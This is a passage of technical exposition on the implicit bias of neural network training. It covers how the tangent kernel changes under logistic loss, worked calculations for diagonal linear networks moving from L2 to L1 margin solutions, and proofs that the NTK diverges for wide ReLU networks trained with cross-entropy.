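The limiting classifier is a kernel machine in the tangent kernel at the limiting direction, and only the examples with the smallest margin have nonzero coefficients. Lyu and Li also prove that it is the hard-margin SVM for that kernel. With the kernel fixed at $K_{\theta_*}$, the SVM problem is convex, so the first-order conditions guarantee an optimal solution. Rescaling the kernel does not change how the SVM classifies inputs. For ReLU networks, the result holds with a suitable choice of gradient at the kinks.

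Under logistic loss, the weights grow without limit, so any finite early contribution, including the initial weights, becomes negligible relative to the total. With squared loss, the weights stop at a finite distance from where they started, so the changes made early, under earlier kernels, remain a meaningful part of the final weights.

This kernel account is weaker than the one that holds in the lazy regime. $K_{\theta_*}$ depends on the labels and on the path of the weights, so nobody can write it down before training. Standard kernel theory assumes that the kernel is independent of the data, so it does not carry over directly. The identity also holds in the limit, which the direction of the weights may approach very slowly.

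In *Properties of the After Kernel*, Long (2021) examined how the tangent kernel changes during ordinary training. Long trained fully connected networks and small convolutional networks for up to 200 epochs on two-class problems (3 against 8 and 5 against 6 from MNIST, and cats against dogs from CIFAR-10). At several points during training, Long computed the tangent kernel and trained a hard-margin SVM with it. For the fully connected networks on MNIST and the convolutional network on cats and dogs, the SVM did much better with the kernel from a few epochs into training than with the initial kernel. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the initial kernel was already good, so there was little to gain. Where the kernel improved, for a long time the SVM was more accurate on test images than the network, but the network eventually caught up.

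The theory predicts this if the kernel's useful features form early and the weights then drift towards the SVM solution for most of training. It is harder to reconcile with the steady rise of the margin in Lyu and Li's MNIST runs. The two are compatible if the late change in the weights' direction changes margins a lot but predictions on new images very little, as the flat test accuracy in those runs suggests.

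### Adam and Muon

Most large models are trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, or with newer methods such as Muon, which orthogonalizes the update of each weight matrix. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin theorem to Adam and Muon. The limiting direction again meets the optimality conditions of a largest-margin problem, but the Euclidean norm is replaced by the largest absolute value of any weight for Adam and by the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix for Muon.

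Gronich and Vardi's theorems need stronger assumptions than those of Lyu and Li. The network must be smooth, for instance with squared ReLU in place of ReLU, and the learning rate must decay faster than $t^{1/L-1}$. They also assume that the direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin, since nobody has proved the counterpart of Ji and Telgarsky's theorem for the optimizers they study. Finally, they omit the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator. As the gradients vanish, this constant would dominate the denominator and make Adam behave much like plain gradient descent, which does not happen in normal training.

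In experiments, two-layer networks were trained to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images until the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin. Adam reached a much larger margin than normalized gradient descent when the margin was defined by the largest weight. The pattern also held for ReLU networks, which the theory does not yet cover.

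The tangent kernel still grows under Adam or Muon, because the scaling $\rho^{2L-2}$ depends on the network and not on the optimizer. But the derivation of the final-kernel identity requires $\theta_*$ itself on the left side of the optimality condition, which is true only for the Euclidean norm. With Adam or Muon a different vector appears there, so Euler's identity no longer applies and the sum of kernel values no longer equals the network's output. The limiting classifier is still a largest-margin linear classifier on the final gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_*)$, but it is not, in general, a kernel machine in the tangent kernel.

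### What the initial kernel misses

Because the final kernel differs in shape from the initial one, the lazy prediction can be wrong about test accuracy as well as training speed. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves how large the gap can be on a simple distribution in $d$ dimensions. The first two coordinates are $(\pm1,0)$ when the label is $+1$ and $(0,\pm1)$ when it is $-1$. The other $d-2$ coordinates are random signs independent of the label.

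A two-layer ReLU network can solve this with four hidden neurons, since two compute $|x_1|$, the other two compute $|x_2|$, and the label is the sign of $|x_1|-|x_2|$. The kernel method is limited to the features of the random initial network, which point in all directions equally. The label equals $x_1^2-x_2^2$, but a kernel that treats all directions alike does not favor this function over the roughly $d^2/2$ products of pairs of coordinates.

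Wei and colleagues show that with up to $d^2$ training examples, and with high probability, every classifier of the form $\sum_i\beta_iK(x_i,x)$, where $K$ is the limiting NTK, has an error above a positive constant. The network that minimizes the logistic loss with a very small penalty on the squared weight norm has an error of at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. For $d=1000$ and a million examples, this bound is a constant times 0.03, while the kernel classifier's error is still above a positive constant.

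The guarantee for the network relies on another of their theorems. For any homogeneous network that can separate the data, the normalized margin at the global minimum of the penalized loss approaches its largest possible value as the penalty strength $\lambda$ goes to zero. This happens because the objective is approximately $e^{-\gamma\rho^L}+\lambda\rho^2$, so a direction with a larger normalized margin $\gamma$ reaches the same logistic loss with a smaller norm $\rho$.

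This does not prove that unpenalized gradient descent beats the kernel on the same data. Gradient descent reaches a direction that meets the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, but that direction may not have the largest margin. Finding the global minimum is also hard in general, and Wei and colleagues' proof that a noisy form of gradient descent finds it in polynomial time covers only two-layer networks of infinite width.

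Their simulations show the difference the penalty can make. They drew 200 training examples in 20 dimensions, labelled by a network with 10 hidden units, and trained a two-layer network from weights of typical size 1, once with a penalty of 0.0005 and once without. Training error reached zero within 50 steps in both cases, and training went on for 20,000. The penalized network moved farther from its start, ended with a larger margin and generalized better. In the unpenalized network, few neurons changed which examples they were active on, so it was still in the kernel regime at the end, even though larger weights would always have lowered the loss.

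## A diagonal linear network, where the exit from the kernel regime can be calculated

Lyu and Li's theorem implies that the tangent kernel of a homogeneous network diverges if training on the logistic loss never stops. The fixed-time theorem of Chizat and colleagues implies that the same network stays lazy up to any chosen time if its output starts at zero and its starting weights are large enough. Neither theorem gives the loss at which the kernel begins to change, but we can calculate it for diagonal linear networks.

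In a diagonal linear network every weight matrix is diagonal, so each input feature passes through its own chain of weights before the final sum. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a two-layer version,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (u_i^2 - v_i^2)\,x_i = w\cdot x, \qquad w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2,$$

in which every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starts at the same value $\alpha$. The squares appear because two layers that start with equal weights keep equal weights, so one number can stand for both. The subtraction allows negative coefficients and makes the output exactly zero at the start, whatever $\alpha$ is. The model can compute only linear functions of $x$, but it is nonlinear in its weights and homogeneous of order 2.

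### How the kernel depends on the coefficients

Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the coefficient $w_i$. By the chain rule, gradient flow moves the weights according to

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -2u_i\,g_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = 2v_i\,g_i.$$

One weight grows at the same relative rate as the other shrinks, so their product never changes:

$$\frac{d(u_iv_i)}{dt} = -2u_iv_i\,g_i + 2u_iv_i\,g_i = 0, \qquad u_iv_i = \alpha^2.$$

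The output's derivatives are $2u_ix_i$ and $-2v_ix_i$, so the tangent kernel is $\sum_i 4(u_i^2+v_i^2)\,x_ix_i'$. Combining the identity $(u^2+v^2)^2 = (u^2-v^2)^2 + 4u^2v^2$ with the constant product gives

$$K_t(x,x') = \sum_{i=1}^{d} 4\sqrt{w_i^2 + 4\alpha^4}\;x_i\,x_i'.$$

At initialization, the tangent kernel is $8\alpha^2\,x\cdot x'$. The factor for feature $i$ stays close to $8\alpha^2$ while $|w_i|$ is much smaller than $2\alpha^2$, and is close to $4|w_i|$ once $|w_i|$ is much larger. The formula holds for any loss function, and the loss determines only how large the coefficients $w_i$ become.

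With a single feature and a single training example with $x=1$ and label $+1$, the margin is $w$ and the exponential loss is $e^{-w}$, which starts at 1. The kernel has doubled when $\sqrt{w^2+4\alpha^4}=4\alpha^2$, so $w=\sqrt{12}\,\alpha^2\approx 3.46\,\alpha^2$. By then $u$ has grown from $\alpha$ to $1.93\alpha$ and $v$ has shrunk to $0.52\alpha$.

| Starting weight $\alpha$ | Coefficient when the kernel has doubled | Loss at that point |
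| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 3.46 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 346 | $10^{-150}$ |

The kernel doubles almost at once when $\alpha=0.1$. With $\alpha=10$, it doubles only after the loss has fallen far below about $10^{-45}$, the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Gradient flow would need a time of about $10^{147}$ to reach that loss, so the network with $\alpha=10$ is lazy in practice, although its kernel grows without limit.

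### Two features and a change of shape

With one feature, only the scale of the kernel can change. With two or more, each feature has its own factor, so the network learns features with large coefficients faster than the others and the kernel changes shape.

Since $w_i$ moves at the rate $-4\sqrt{w_i^2+4\alpha^4}\;g_i$, dividing by the square root gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\Big(\frac{w_i}{2\alpha^2}\Big) = -4\,g_i.$$

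Consider one training example $x=(2,1)$ with label $+1$ and exponential loss, and let $q=2w_1+w_2$ be its margin. Then $g_i=-x_ie^{-q}$. Writing $s$ for four times the integral of $e^{-q}$ over training so far, the solution is

$$w_1 = 2\alpha^2\sinh 2s, \qquad w_2 = 2\alpha^2\sinh s, \qquad \frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{1}{2\cosh s}.$$

A lazy-training analysis would freeze the kernel at $8\alpha^2\,x\cdot x'$, which makes training equivalent to ordinary logistic regression on $w$. The direction of $w$ would then converge to that of the hard-margin SVM solution, the $w$ with the smallest Euclidean ($L_2$) norm that satisfies $2w_1+w_2\ge1$. That solution is $(0.4,\,0.2)$, so the ratio $w_2/w_1$ would be one half. The network starts with that ratio, but as $s$ grows the ratio falls to zero and $w$ ends up pointing along the first axis. This is the direction of $(0.5,\,0)$, which satisfies the same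 constraint with the smallest sum of absolute values (the $L_1$ norm). Minimizing the $L_1$ norm tends to favor sparse solutions, those with many coefficients at zero.

The margin is $q=2\alpha^2(2\sinh 2s+\sinh s)$, so $s$ and the ratio depend only on $q/\alpha^2$. We can therefore compute the loss $e^{-q}$ at which the classifier reaches any point between the two solutions.

| Ratio $w_2/w_1$ | $q/\alpha^2$ | Loss, $\alpha=0.1$ | Loss, $\alpha=1$ | Loss, $\alpha=10$ |
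| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.005 | $10^{-229}$ |
| 0.25 | 31 | 0.73 | $3\times10^{-14}$ | $10^{-1354}$ |
| 0.05 | 816 | 0.0003 | $10^{-354}$ | about $10^{-35{,}000}$ |

At a training loss of 0.0003, the network with $\alpha=0.1$ gives a nearly sparse classifier, the one with $\alpha=10$ gives the kernel classifier, and the one with $\alpha=1$ gives a classifier between the two.

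### The order of the two limits

The norm that training minimizes in this network depends on whether the starting scale or the training time goes to infinity first. If the starting scale does, training is lazy and selects the smallest $L_2$ norm. If the training time does, the network selects the smallest $L_1$ norm whatever its starting scale. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* that this difference in order explains why the two results seem to contradict each other.

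In the example, if the training time $t$ is fixed and $\alpha$ grows, the margin at time $t$ is only about $\log(\alpha^2t)$, so $q/\alpha^2$ goes to zero and the ratio goes to one half. Letting $t$ go to infinity afterwards does not change this, because the limiting model is already the linearized one. If $\alpha$ is fixed and $t$ grows instead, the margin increases without bound, so $q/\alpha^2$ goes to infinity and the ratio goes to zero. This holds for every $\alpha$, so letting $\alpha$ grow afterwards does not recover the kernel solution.

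The same argument shows that squared loss leads to the sparse solution only when the starting weights are small, whereas exponential loss eventually leads to it from any starting scale. Suppose the network minimizes $\frac12(q-y)^2$ for a target $y$. The formulas for $w_1$ and $w_2$ still hold, with $s$ now four times the accumulated error, but $q$ stops at $y$. The final ratio $w_2/w_1$ therefore depends on $y/\alpha^2$. For $y=1$ it is 0.498 with $\alpha=1$, 0.14 with $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.014 with $\alpha=0.01$. As $\alpha$ grows, the ratio approaches one half even if training finishes first, so the limits of long training and large $\alpha$ can be exchanged.

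### The penalty between $L_1$ and $L_2$

With many examples, integrating the equation for $w_i$ gives

$$\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\Big(\frac{w_i}{2\alpha^2}\Big) = \sum_{n}a_n\,x_{n,i},$$

where $a_n$ is four times the training signal that example $n$ has contributed so far. Woodworth and colleagues noticed that this has the form of an optimality condition. If a vector $w$ minimizes some function $Q(w)$ subject to $w\cdot x_n=y_n$ for all $n$, then the gradient of $Q$ at $w$ must be a weighted sum of the $x_n$. So they looked for the function whose derivative with respect to $w_i$ is $\operatorname{arcsinh}(w_i/2\alpha^2)$, and found

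$$Q_\alpha(w) = \alpha^2\sum_{i=1}^{d} q\Big(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\Big), \qquad q(z) = 2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac z2.$$

(The function $q(z)$ is unrelated to the margin $q$.) If gradient flow on squared loss fits the data exactly, it reaches the solution that minimizes $Q_\alpha$. This penalty comes from the starting weights and the way the model uses them, not from a term added to the loss.

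For small $z$, $q(z)$ is about $z^2/4$, so a large $\alpha$ makes $Q_\alpha$ proportional to the squared $L_2$ norm. For large $|z|$, $q(z)$ behaves like $|z|\log|z|$, so $Q_\alpha$ divided by $\log(1/\alpha^2)$ approaches the $L_1$ norm as $\alpha$ goes to zero. Woodworth and colleagues prove that a polynomially large $\alpha$ is enough to come close to the smallest $L_2$ norm, but that coming close to the smallest $L_1$ norm can require an exponentially small $\alpha$.

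Which of the two solutions training reaches can determine whether the model generalizes. If the true function depends on only $r$ of $d$ features, the smallest-$L_1$ solution needs on the order of $r\log d$ examples to predict well, while the smallest-$L_2$ solution needs on the order of $d$. However, small starting weights make training slow at first, because they are near the saddle point where all weights are zero.

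### Where classification leaves the kernel regime

Under exponential loss, only the direction of $w$ matters to the classifier, so we can divide $w$ by its smallest margin $\gamma$. The coefficients enter the condition above only through $w_i/\alpha^2$, which equals $(w_i/\gamma)/(\alpha^2/\gamma)$. A classifier trained to margin $\gamma$ from scale $\alpha$ therefore satisfies the same equation as one with margin 1 and squared starting scale $\alpha^2/\gamma$. Since $\gamma$ grows during training, training longer has the same effect as starting with smaller weights.

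Moroshko and colleagues made this precise for a network of depth $D$, in which $w_i=u_i^D-v_i^D$. They stop training when the average exponential loss reaches $\epsilon$ and let $\alpha$ go to infinity and $\epsilon$ to zero together. The outcome depends on how $\log(1/\epsilon)$, which is close to the smallest margin, compares with $\alpha^D$:

| How accurately training fits the data | Limiting classifier |
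| --- | --- |
| $\log(1/\epsilon)$ grows more slowly than $\alpha^D$ | Largest margin for the $L_2$ norm, as the initial kernel predicts |
| $\log(1/\epsilon)$ is about $\alpha^D/\mu$ for a constant $\mu$ | Largest margin for the penalty $Q_\mu$, under a condition on the support vectors |
| $\log(1/\epsilon)$ grows faster than $\alpha^D$ | Largest margin for the $L_1$ norm, under the same condition |

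The kernel regime thus ends when the loss reaches $\exp(-\Theta(\alpha^D))$. The exponent $D$ appears because a coefficient has to reach a size of about $\alpha^D$ before the weights that produce it have changed by a fixed fraction. In the penalty, $\mu$ replaces $\alpha^2$ for depth 2, and deeper networks have their own similar function.

The condition concerns the support vectors, the training examples with the smallest margin. The signals $a_n$ accumulate over the whole of training, but the optimality condition for a largest-margin classifier allows only the final support vectors to have nonzero weight. If an example lies close to the boundary for a long time and then moves away, its early contribution stays in the sum and may not become negligible. Moroshko and colleagues therefore require that, from a point well inside the kernel regime onwards, any example that is not a support vector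 at the end keeps a margin larger than the smallest one by some fixed factor.

Neither the kernel result nor the claim that the network leaves the kernel regime at this boundary needs this condition. The linearized model almost always satisfies the condition, so a network that violates it no longer behaves like its linearization. A network that satisfies it maximizes the $Q_\mu$ margin, which differs from the $L_2$ margin.

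For $D>2$, Lyu and Li's theorem requires the final direction to meet the first-order conditions for the penalty $\sum_i |w_i|^{2/D}$. The $L_1$ result is consistent with this only if the largest-$L_1$-margin classifier also meets those conditions. On many datasets it does not, so the support-vector condition must fail there. The analysis of Moroshko and colleagues leaves open which direction such networks reach as $\alpha$ and $1/\epsilon$ grow together.

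For depth 2 and a fixed $\alpha$, later work showed that the result about the final classifier holds without the condition. The equation for $\operatorname{arcsinh}(w_i/2\alpha^2)$ is an example of mirror flow, which is gradient flow in which the gradient drives a transformed version of the weights. Pesme, Dragomir and Flammarion (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data*, proved that mirror flow on separable data converges in direction to a largest-margin classifier. The shape of the transformation's potential far from the origin determines the norm that defines the margin. For this network that norm is $L_1$ for every $\alpha$, so the weights converge in direction to the largest-$L_1$-margin classifier, provided that it is unique. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

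Convergence can be extremely slow. In the example with $x=(2,1)$, the margin must reach about $206\,\alpha^2$ before the ratio $w_2/w_1$ falls to 0.1. With $x=(1,\,0.9)$, where the second feature is almost as useful as the first, it must reach about $10^{10}\alpha^2$. Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, found the same effect when they extended mirror flow theory to nonlinear homogeneous networks. Their version of the potential has a smoothing parameter, which equals $4\alpha^4$ in this network. Every value leads to the same $L_1$ margin, but with larger values the weights must grow much larger before the $L_1$ shape appears, and convergence can take exponentially longer.

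Moroshko and colleagues estimate that a two-layer network must reach a margin of about $\alpha^2\exp(1/\delta)$ to come within $\delta$ of the $L_1$ limit, while a deeper network with $D$ layers needs only $\alpha^D$ times a polynomial in $1/\delta$.

### What the simulations found

Moroshko and colleagues trained diagonal networks on tiny datasets, most of them with three examples in three dimensions. In three dimensions, the direction of $w$ is a point on a sphere, so they could plot its whole path. As in Lyu and Li's MNIST runs, they raised the step size as the loss fell.

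In the simplest dataset, the $L_2$ and $L_1$ solutions have the same support vectors. Networks with $\alpha=100$ went first to the $L_2$ (kernel) solution, then followed the path of $Q_\mu$ solutions as $\mu$ fell, and ended at the $L_1$ solution. Networks with small starting weights skipped the kernel solution and headed more directly to the $L_1$ solution. With $\alpha=100$, the loss had to fall to about $10^{-8700}$ before the network moved visibly away from the $L_2$ solution, and to a number with four million zeros after the decimal point before it got close to the $L_1$ solution. Even with $\alpha=1$, getting that close required a loss of about $10^{-434}$.

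On another dataset the support vectors changed during training. The path followed the $Q_\mu$ solutions until $\mu$ was about 0.04 and then left them, even for very large $\alpha$. A third dataset had many $L_1$ solutions with equal margins, and the starting scale determined which one the network reached. Large starting weights led to the one with the smallest $L_2$ norm, so the early kernel phase permanently affected the final classifier. This is an exception to the common claim that the starting scale does not affect where training on exponential loss ends.

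They also measured the change in the tangent kernel directly, as one minus the cosine similarity between the kernel matrices at the start and at time $t$. This measure ignores changes in scale but detects changes in shape. Smaller starting weights and greater depth both made the kernel change at a higher loss.

At ordinary starting scales and losses, the classifier was close to neither the $L_2$ nor the $L_1$ solution. The hand calculation agrees: with $\alpha=1$ and a loss between 0.005 and $3\times10^{-14}$, the ratio $w_2/w_1$ lies between 0.45 and 0.25, clearly below the kernel's prediction of 0.5 but still far from zero. An argument that relies on either limit can therefore be wrong about the classifier that training produces in real networks, where nobody knows the counterpart of $Q_\mu$.

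### Lazy until when?

For any target loss, a diagonal network can be started at a large enough scale that its tangent kernel barely changes before it reaches that loss. But if the starting scale is fixed and training continues to a low enough loss, the kernel changes by an arbitrarily large amount. The same network can therefore defensibly be described as always lazy or never lazy, depending on when training stops, so a claim that a classifier trains in the kernel regime is incomplete unless it specifies the loss at which training stops.

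The initial-kernel account holds again if training stops while the margin is still small compared with $\alpha^D$, if the weights start larger, or if the loss is switched to squared loss and the starting scale is large enough. If the depth-2 network is instead trained to its limit, the sparse classifier is still the SVM for the final kernel, as in any homogeneous network. That kernel is proportional to $\sum_i|w_i|\,x_ix_i'$ at the limiting $w$, so it no longer includes features with zero coefficients.

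Stopping time also matters under squared loss when the starting weights are tiny. In *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, Berthier (2025) compared the average of $w$ over training so far with the lasso, which is least squares plus an explicit $L_1$ penalty. As the starting weights shrink to zero, the average at each suitably rescaled time minimizes the lasso objective with a penalty inversely proportional to that time. The result is exact when the lasso solutions, multiplied by the inverse of the penalty strength, change monotonically as the penalty weakens, and approximate otherwise. Weight decay adds another timescale. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) showed that a diagonal network with large starting weights and a small penalty $\lambda$ leaves the $L_2$ solution abruptly at a time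 of about $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$.

In this model, the starting scale has the same role as width in the NTK theorems. Woodworth and colleagues studied a version with $k$ hidden units per feature and random starting weights, trained on squared loss. They found that the relevant scale is $k$ times the variance of the individual weights. A wide network can therefore be in the kernel regime even if its weights and outputs start small.

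A calculation like the one above shows what this means for classification. Take one feature and the standard NTK scaling,

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_jb_j,$$

with all $a_j$ and $b_j$ starting as independent standard normal draws. Let $w$ be the coefficient of $x$ and let $S=\frac1k\sum_j(a_j^2+b_j^2)$, so that the tangent kernel is $S\,xx'$. Gradient flow keeps $S^2-4w^2/k$ constant. Since $S$ starts near 2 and $w$ starts at order 1,

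$$K_t(x,x') \approx 2\sqrt{1+\frac{w^2}{k}}\;xx'.$$

The kernel doubles when $w$ reaches $\sqrt{3k}$, where $k$ is the width. For one example with $x=1$ and exponential loss, the loss at that point is about $3\times10^{-8}$ when the width is 100 and about $10^{-75}$ when it is 10,000.

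## Wide networks trained with cross-entropy, whose kernel provably moves

The diagonal network leaves the kernel regime at a loss we can calculate, but it computes only linear functions of its input. Lyu and Li's theorem covers nonlinear networks, but it requires homogeneity, which rules out bias terms in the later layers, and it applies only once the loss is below a threshold. In *Divergence of Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) dropped both requirements. They proved that when an ordinary fully connected or residual ReLU network trains on cross-entropy, its tangent kernel cannot stay close to the limiting NTK throughout training, whatever its width.

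### The theorem

The networks have several hidden layers, each with $m$ ReLU neurons and bias terms, and use the NTK scaling. A residual network also adds each layer's input to its output. Gradient flow trains all the weights on the logistic loss, summed over $n$ examples from two classes.

Let $K_\infty$ be the limiting NTK and $\lambda_0$ the smallest eigenvalue of its $n\times n$ matrix on the training inputs. For any starting weights, there are two inputs $x$ and $x'$ with

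$$\sup_{t\ge0}\,\big|K_t(x,x')-K_\infty(x,x')\big| \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_0}{2n^2}.$$

Under cross-entropy, the kernel's change during training stays above a fixed positive number that does not depend on the network's width. Under squared loss, the change goes to zero as the network gets wider.

The theorem would be vacuous if $\lambda_0$ were zero. Jacot and colleagues had shown that it is positive for inputs on a sphere, and Yu and colleagues extend this to any distinct inputs in a bounded region. A bias acts like an extra input coordinate that always equals 1. Adding that coordinate and rescaling each input to length 1 puts the inputs at distinct points on the upper half of a sphere, so the inner product of any two is strictly between $-1$ and $1$. The kernel of the first ReLU layer is a power series in this inner product, with no negative coefficients and infinitely many positive ones.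 The matrix of $k$-th powers of the inner products has ones on its diagonal, and its other entries shrink to zero as $k$ grows, so it approaches the identity matrix. Some terms of the series are therefore positive definite and the rest are positive semidefinite, so the sum is positive definite. Later layers preserve this.

That argument does not use the labels, and the theorem does not assume that the data are separable in any particular way. When the kernel matrix is positive definite, the kernel model can fit any labelling of the training inputs.

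### The proof by contradiction

Let $u_i$ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong label on example $i$, which is also the size of the training signal from that example. With labels $y_i=\pm1$, $u_i = 1/(1+e^{y_if(x_i)})$. The summed loss $E$ falls at the rate

$$-\frac{dE}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} y_iu_i\,K_t(x_i,x_j)\,y_ju_j \;\ge\; \lambda_{\min}(K_t)\sum_i u_i^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(K_t)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at time $t$.

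Yu and colleagues write this in terms of the Lyapunov function $V=-\sum_i\log(1-u_i)$, a quantity that can only decrease. Since $1-u_i$ is the probability of the correct label, $V$ is the training loss. The proof sketch in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, the longer version of the same paper, omits the minus sign, which would make $V$ negative. The appendix includes it, and the proof is unaffected.

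Suppose the kernel stays within $\lambda_0/(2n^2)$ of $K_\infty$ at all times on every pair of training inputs. The kernel matrix has $n^2$ entries, so its smallest eigenvalue differs from $\lambda_0$ by at most $\lambda_0/2$ and never falls below $\lambda_0/2$.

The loss must then go to zero. It only decreases, so it approaches some limit $E_*$. If $E_*$ were positive, at every moment at least one example would have a loss of at least $E_*/n$, and its $u_i$ would be at least $1-e^{-E_*/n}$. By the inequality above, the loss would then fall at no less than some fixed rate and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So $E_*=0$, which requires every margin $y_if(x_i)$ to grow without limit.

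If the network's output becomes unbounded during training, so does its kernel. The output is $f(x)=\sum_j a_jh_j(x)$, where $h_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ in the last hidden layer and $a_j$ is its output weight. If this sum is unbounded, then $h_j$ or $a_j$ is unbounded for some neuron. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $a_j$ is $h_j$, and its derivative with respect to the neuron's bias is $\sqrt{2/m}\,a_j$ whenever the neuron is active. The kernel value $K_t(x,x)$ is the sum of all the squared derivatives, so it includes both squares and cannot stay bounded. This contradicts the assumption that the kernel stays near $K_\infty$. The same argument applies to residual networks, using the bias at the end of the last block.

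The last step also gives a number. Keeping only those two groups of derivatives and applying $a^2+b^2\ge2ab$ and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$K_t(x,x) \;\ge\; \sum_j h_j(x)^2 + \frac2m\sum_{j\ \text{active}}a_j^2 \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{\frac2m}\;|f(x)|.$$

This inequality holds throughout training, for any loss. At a width of 2,000, the kernel value must be at least 0.063 times the logit. In a wide network, the inequality forces the kernel to change only once the logit reaches the order of $\sqrt m$.

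### How much the lower bound means

The constant $\lambda_0/(2n^2)$ is smaller than it needs to be. An $n \times n$ matrix whose entries are at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value has norm at most $n\varepsilon$, which is tighter than $n^2\varepsilon$, so the same proof works with $\lambda_0/(2n)$. This larger constant is still tiny when $n$ is large. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the same of their own bound but argue that it still makes kernel regression a difficult approximation. The bound by itself does not support this, because moving every entry of the kernel matrix by $\lambda_0/(2n^2)$ changes each eigenvalue by at most $\lambda_0/(2n)$, which for 1,000 examples is 0.05% of the smallest eigenvalue.

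The proof shows more than the bound, because it splits training into two cases. If the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays above some positive constant, the loss goes to zero, which makes the kernel unbounded. Otherwise, the kernel matrix comes arbitrarily close to being singular, and some entry must have moved by about $\lambda_0/n$ or more. The small constant in the bound matters only in this second case.

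The argument extends to other convex losses that always decrease as the margin grows. It does not apply to squared loss, because the gradient of that loss is zero once the output equals the target.

### What the experiments showed

To illustrate the theorem, Yu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons on six points evenly spaced around a circle, with labels alternating between two classes. Over 10,000 epochs at a step size of 0.1, the outputs at all six points kept growing in magnitude. They also plotted the kernel at several epochs, holding one input fixed and moving the other around the circle. The plotted curve moved steadily away from where it started.

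They also trained a four-layer network of width 500 to tell odd from even MNIST digits, for 100,000 epochs at a step size of 0.5. The kernel values at three chosen points diverged. The plots leave out the first ten epochs, so they show the long drift but not how much the kernel changed early in learning, when it often changes fastest.

The experiments confirm that the kernel moves during training, but they do not test how the timing of this movement depends on width. They compare widths of 200, 1,000 and 2,000 only at initialization, where the kernel converges as the width grows.

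Yu and colleagues acknowledge two gaps. Their experiments suggest that the kernel tends to infinity, but they have not proved it, because their theorems about diverging outputs assume a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue that they establish only within a proof by contradiction. They also have no rate. Lyu and Li's rates fill both gaps for homogeneous networks that get below the loss threshold, but the questions remain open for networks with biases throughout.

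### Fixed training time and modest width

The theorem leaves room for a wide network to stay near its initial kernel for a very long time, and other work proves that it does. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, studied a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, inputs of length 1 and the logistic loss. Their result depends on how well the initial kernel separates the classes. The kernel margin $\gamma$ measures this. It is a number for which some direction $U$ in weight space, of length at most 1, satisfies

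$$y_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0)\cdot U \;\ge\; \gamma \qquad\text{for every training example } i.$$

Moving the weights a distance $D$ along $U$ raises every margin by at least about $\gamma D$ while the network stays close to linear. Ji and Telgarsky state the condition in the infinite-width limit and also require the movement to be spread over the neurons, so that none moves by more than $1/\sqrt m$. The margin $\gamma$ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

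To reach an average loss of $\epsilon$ with failure probability of order $\delta$, let

$$R = \frac4\gamma\Big(\sqrt{2\log(4n/\delta)}+\log(4/\epsilon)\Big).$$

A width of $4096\,R^2/\gamma^6$ is then enough, gradient descent needs about $2R^2/\epsilon$ steps of size 1, and no neuron's weights move by more than $4R/(\gamma\sqrt m)$. The width grows only with the square of the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$. For 1,000 examples, $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.5$ (the largest margin this kind of network can have under the paper's definition), the bounds give 1.6 million steps and a width of 2 billion to reach a loss of 0.01. Reaching 0.0001 takes 200 times as many steps but only twice the width.

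With a fixed kernel, the accumulated training signal grows only like $\log T$ in the training time $T$, because the logistic signal is never larger than the loss, and the loss falls roughly like $1/t$. Bounding each example's signal by 1 would only show that the accumulated signal is at most $T$. Jacot and colleagues' exponent is the accumulated signal divided by the square root of the width, so it is small whenever the width is much larger than $(\log T)^2$. Ji and Telgarsky's proof makes this precise for gradient descent. Earlier analyses had a factor of $\sqrt T$ and needed widths polynomial in the training time.

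Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, reached a similar conclusion without linearizing the network. They use a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. The curvature of the training loss has a part that is never negative and a part equal to the training signals times the network's own second derivatives. The signals are no larger than the loss and the second derivatives are of order $1/\sqrt m$, so

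$$\lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2F(w)\big) \;\ge\; -\frac{c}{\sqrt m}\,F(w),$$

where $F$ is the average training loss and $c$ depends on the activation and the size of the inputs. The loss surface becomes more nearly convex as the network gets wider and also as the loss falls, and this lets them borrow arguments from ordinary logistic regression.

If the initial outputs are at most $C$ in size and the kernel margin is $\gamma$, they show that weights with loss $\epsilon$ exist at a distance of

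$$\frac{2C+\log(1/\epsilon)}{\gamma}$$

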